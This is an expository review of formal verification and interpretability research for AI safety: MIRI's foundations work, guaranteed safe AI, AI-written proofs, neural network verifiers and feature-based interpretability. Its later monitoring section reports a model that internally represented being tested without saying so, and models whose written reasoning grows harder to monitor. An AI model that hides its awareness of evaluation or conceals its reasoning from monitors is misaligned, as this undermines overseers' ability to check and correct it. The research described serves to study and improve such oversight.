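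Soares replied that small decisions early in a design can cause serious problems later. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and the choice was still causing security flaws decades later. He also said that an AGI's code would not need a literal proof of safety to be worth running. Muehlhauser had stated a stronger position for MIRI in 2013, when he wrote that a friendly AI definitely won't work without a proof.

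By December 2020 Soares had concluded that the search for new foundations had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work (MIRI, 2020). He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Progress had also been too slow, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project.

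Outsiders can't judge between Soares's explanations without the technical details. They do know that one small institute, which spent about $7.4 million on all its work in 2020, could not find a transparent replacement for gradient descent in three years. This is good evidence that the problem is hard, but only weakly suggests that it has no solution.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 a larger group of researchers proposed another way to build AI with safety guarantees. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a family of approaches with three components:

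- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

At the time, David Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that pursued the same idea. His co-authors included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

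Suppose the specification is that an AI must never harm anyone. The verifier cannot check this from the AI's code alone, because whether an action causes harm depends on what happens next. It needs the world model to predict the action's consequences, and formal definitions of harm and causation, which are hard to write. The guarantee may be a proof that covers all inputs, or only an upper limit on the probability of harm. It applies to the AI together with the hardware and software around it, so in principle people could have a guarantee without understanding the AI's neural network.

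Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but as engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for better theory but a weaker one for formal proof, since bridge engineers work with approximate models and safety margins.

Max Tegmark, another co-author, hopes to verify what networks have learned. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he described an automated method that extracts a trained network's algorithm as Python code. The researchers then translate the code into Dafny, a language for formal verification, and prove it correct. In a toy example, the network had learned to add, and the proof covered all numbers, including those absent from the training data.

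This approach may not work for everything a network learns. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm she had discovered, but not the one she uses to recognise her mother. Muehlhauser's sketch divided an AI in a similar way, leaving perception unverified.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to the complete sets of symbolic rules needed to derive guarantees. Like Muehlhauser, Dickson used Mars as an example. Engineers formally verified software that helped land the Perseverance rover, but proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of the risk.

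Dickson thought biology would be far harder. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed DNA synthesis machines with proofs of safety. Dickson argued that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect a person, scientists would have to simulate a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a proof, a buyer would have to inspect the machine to check that it matched the one in the proof and had no back door.

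One reader of Dickson's post replied that he was attacking a stronger claim than the proposals made. Nobody has to prove that an arbitrary piece of DNA is harmless if they can prove that a machine cannot make any of the pathogens on a list. Such a proof would not cover pathogens missing from the list, just as Vassev's would not cover traffic hazards he had not thought of, but people could at least write the specification. Hatfield-Dodds understood the proposal as Dickson did, and said it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

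Omohundro's reply resembled Klein's argument. He said engineers do not need to verify every possible system because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another reader agreed that a programmer could prove that a program does what its owner wants, but said that proving the program will not damage anything else is much harder. The programmer would have to describe everything the program might affect, since a series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's server.

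Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objected that someone still has to show that a world model matches reality. He would rather people asked directly what could go wrong and why. He is right that the uncertainty remains, but a written model gives critics specific assumptions to challenge. He also doubted that verified software could replace AI, because it would not match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He supports formal verification as one approach among several and mainly opposes exaggerated claims about it.

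### Proofs written by AI

Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving theorems, but he saw much less evidence that it would help with models and specifications. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make verification much cheaper. He argued that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because a proof checker, a small program that people have verified, will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again.

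Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) supports Muehlhauser's view. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases fixed them before completing the proof. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026).

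The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on huge numbers of unusual inputs. Claude's proofs cover 239 of the project's test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program will finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The guarantee depends on the processor and operating system behaving as they do in Anthropic's mathematical model.

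In 2014 Muehlhauser thought that verification might scale to the core of an AI if, among other things, people had "huge libraries of verified code". Less than 13 years later, AI can produce such libraries. Their guarantee is narrower than seL4's, however, because a library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer.

The result also weakens Klein's case against post-mortem verification. The libraries' developers had not designed them for proof, and finding a flaw late is less of a problem if an AI can repair it. But Klein also valued planning for proof because it led to designs in which people could see why the system worked. Claude's proofs average nearly 1.5 million lines per library. People can trust them because a program has checked every step, but few will read one to learn how a library works. A system can therefore be proved correct without being transparent, although Muehlhauser's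 essay treated proof and transparency as closely linked.

Anthropic also had an unusually easy specification to work with. "Does not crash" means much the same thing for every program, and the test programs already existed. The proofs concern ordinary code. To verify an AI that makes decisions, someone would first have to state formally what people want from it, which Steinhardt considered the hard part.

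## Checking and interpreting neural networks after training

Muehlhauser's hedge was to make opaque methods easier to inspect. People need this hedge only if the most capable methods tend to be the least transparent, as he claimed.

### Does capability cost transparency?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Her argument concerned structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. She wrote that complicated models often predict no better than simple ones when such data is well prepared.

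One of her examples was COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS may use more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

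Rudin argued that such results can be expected when many different models fit the data about equally well, because at least one of them is likely to be simple enough for people to understand. She also objected to explaining black-box models after training. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be as complicated as the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere, and users may not know where.

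Rudin's case is strong for data in tables, such as the data behind Nusser's airbag models, but it doesn't extend far into language. Unlike the columns of a table, the words of a sentence don't have fixed meanings, so a language model has to form its own concepts from them, and people struggle to read those concepts. Rudin did describe an image classifier that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures, with little loss of accuracy. But identifying bird species is a much narrower task than writing essays and programs, and nobody has built a readable model that does those as well as a large neural network. For now, the trade-off between readability and performance is real for language, though it reflects what people have managed to build so far and may not be unavoidable.

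### Tacchella's interval method

In 2009, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella showed how to prove that a trained neural network's output stays within set limits. Muehlhauser's essay, which MIRI published, cites their work in a footnote. Tacchella, who teaches at the University of Genoa, explained the method to Muehlhauser in *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*.

Their networks used functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, and no algorithm can settle every question in a logic that includes these functions. Pulina and Tacchella therefore checked a cruder version of the network, which takes a range of inputs and returns a range containing every output the real network could produce from them, and usually more. If that whole range is within the limits, the real network's outputs must be too.

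When the checking software finds inputs that seem to break a limit, engineers run the real network on them. If the network does break the limit, they have to fix it. Otherwise the violation is spurious, caused by the crude version of the network that the software checked, so they make the ranges finer and try again.

A network with two nodes illustrates this. Let y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, and x ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are too loose to prove the claim. But y could reach 2 only if x were 2 in the first term and at most 1 in the second, which is impossible because x has the same value in both. At x = 2 the network outputs 1, so the violation is spurious. The engineer then splits the input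 range into three pieces.

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

None of the bounds goes above 1.5, which completes the proof.

In fact y rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. For x above 1, a piece of width w gives an upper bound of 1 + w. Proving that y never exceeds 1.1 therefore takes ten pieces between 1 and 2, and no number of pieces will prove the true claim that y never exceeds 1. Tacchella acknowledged that refinement could go on for ever, but said a reasonable number of rounds was often enough. The number of boxes to check also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each input into ten pieces makes 100,000 boxes for a network with five inputs, and 10³⁰⁷² for one that reads a small colour picture of 3,072 numbers.

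Muehlhauser asked whether the method made a network more transparent. Tacchella said that it gave no further insight into which neurons implement which "reasoning rule". In the example, an engineer could check every row of the table without noticing that y levels off at 1. The method offers a "behavioral explanation". Engineers learn whether the network meets its specification and, if it doesn't, where it fails, so they can collect more data around those points. Pulina and Tacchella also had an automated repair procedure, which retrained the network using the results of the checks.

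### From collision avoidance to image recognition

The interval method gives a loose bound because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that a ReLU has only two states, passing its input through or returning 0. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, which the standard simplex algorithm handles well. In the example, y = x when the second ReLU returns 0, which happens only when x ≤ 1. Otherwise, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. These two cases prove that y never exceeds 1, which the interval method could not prove.

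A network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ cases to check. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, temporarily letting some nodes break the ReLU rule. It corrects these nodes as it goes and splits into cases only when necessary. Verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so the search may still take exponentially long in the worst case.

Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden nodes. The team proved that the network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Both properties matter for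 safety, and each proof covers every situation that fits the description.

Researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition since 2020. The 2026 contest had 13 entrants (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, which have 13,000 weights each. One benchmark uses vision transformers, which have the same basic architecture as language models, but the ones used here have at most 76,000 weights. Classifiers that distinguish 100 kinds of object have up to 3.8 million. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

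However, the questions about image classifiers are usually narrower. An entrant might have to prove that small changes to one picture never alter its label, and the proof doesn't cover other pictures. VGGNet16 also accounts for only 18 of the 3,618 problems.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, bounds each node with linear functions instead of fixed intervals and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. Two researchers at Stony Brook University came second with Vibecheck, which they built in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code. SobolBox, which mainly samples a network's inputs and outputs without using its internals, came twelfth. It was entered in only 11 of the 30 benchmarks, so its rank is not a fair measure of black-box testing. Its developer concedes that a "safe" result from SobolBox is not a proof.

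Rounding causes trouble even for sound methods, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic but computers round numbers. The network that runs may therefore behave slightly differently from the one in the proof. In 2026 the organisers stopped counting a violation as a refutation of another tool's proof if it appears only within a small numerical tolerance.

A language model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times the size of VGGNet16. Even if the tools could handle a model that large, engineers would need a precisely stated property to prove. Nobody knows how to write "honest" as a condition on a language model's activity, the way engineers can write "far away" as a condition on a few of ACAS Xu's five inputs.

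### Looking inside language models

Interpretability researchers want the kind of explanation that Tacchella's method does not provide. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how the most powerful systems work. In 2013 he had doubted that an opaque perception module would necessarily make an AI dangerous, but modern language models are opaque throughout.

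Early researchers had some success with image models, where they found a neuron that detected cars by responding to wheels underneath. But in language models, most neurons seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixtures into "features" that people can recognise. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought even a small model might have a billion or more, in which case the team had found about 3% of them.

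He hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and said that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His best evidence that interpretability could be useful was an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams had to find it. Several teams succeeded, some with interpretability tools.

Knowing a model's features isn't enough to explain how it gets from a question to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced part of a language model with a trained substitute that uses readable features instead of neurons. Their largest substitute for an 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on half the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they added the substitute's errors back in so that the final output matched the original model's exactly, then graphed how the features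 affect one another.

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for instance, the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote the right letter in the right position. "National" seems to matter little. The researchers suspected it works mainly by influencing attention, which their graphs did not explain. Attention is the process by which a model selects which earlier words to draw on. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added an explanation of attention four months later in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

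Each graph still covers only one prompt. Rudin's objection also applies, since the replacement model may reach the same output as the original by different steps. The Anthropic team tested for this by altering features and checking whether the effects matched the graph. The effects generally matched, with some deviations.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models with nearly all the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They tested the models on simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The parts of the network that performed these tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as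 much computing power as equally capable ordinary ones, so no company is likely to build its best models this way.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that ordinary networks were never as tangled as people thought. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the circuit that first persuaded researchers of superposition, but he now thinks they misread that circuit. He thinks neurons mostly come to detect related patterns as they learn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" to anyone who has not watched the neuron develop.

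In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that a single main job accounts for about 90% of neurons' roles, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons in an older model. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong contributor testingthewaters (2026) found the work persuasive but noted that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether it applies to the labs' unpublished architectures. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from enough to predict what billions of connections will do together.

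### From explanation to monitoring

The largest teams have meanwhile lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., December 2025) described how Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety within 18 months.

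Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a snapshot of the original model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information in the snapshot.

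Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. Seth and Sankarapu said behavioural tests could not supply this kind of evidence. However, the method's training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. The descriptions also cover only what is present in the model at one moment, not how the model computed it.

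Lindsey wants such tools partly because the reasoning that models write before answering is becoming less useful as evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic now uses text-based tools as the basis for monitors on models in use, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Monitors could still meet Amodei's goal for 2027 because it didn't require a complete explanation of a model, but they have not done so yet.

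### Muehlhauser's open questions

Muehlhauser asked how transparency changes with scale. For neural networks, the answer depends on whether people want to understand the parts or the whole. Cammarata retrained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found the neurons readable at every size. In a small version, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for specific cars. Understanding the whole network gets harder as it grows, because it has more parts and far more connections between them. Even for short prompts, the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues can have millions of connections before pruning and tens of thousands afterwards. These researchers did not study Muehlhauser's comparison between 100,000 rules and a Bayes net with 100,000 nodes, so their results don't settle it. But a large rule system would presumably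 have the same problem, since a person can read any one rule without seeing how they all interact.

The type of method is a poor guide to transparency. Gao's sparse and ordinary models are both transformers, but the sparse ones are much easier to read. The difference is even clearer in Cammarata's image model, where almost no neurons in the last layer of the original version were interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% were. Other researchers had devised those improvements to help networks learn, so in this case capability and transparency rose together. A funder who followed Muehlhauser's advice by backing logic-based systems and avoiding neural networks would have missed these differences.

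He also wondered how much a good interface could help. In a footnote, he observed that a computer emulation of a human brain would at first be mostly a black box, even though people could search every bit of it, but that it would probably speed up neuroscience. Something similar has happened with neural networks, whose weights were always available to anyone who had the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It picks up intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than earlier versions did, without any change to the model. It also gives people a rough way to check what a network "believes", which Muehlhauser considered an advantage of Bayes nets.

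Better displays also help. Even a pruned graph is too dense to take in at once, so Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive viewer for following one path at a time. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version for openly available models. Such tools therefore provide a large "transparency boost", although nobody has measured how much of the recent progress comes from them rather than from changes in the networks. But a fluent description of a model's internal state can be wrong in ways that raw numbers cannot, and people are more likely to believe it.
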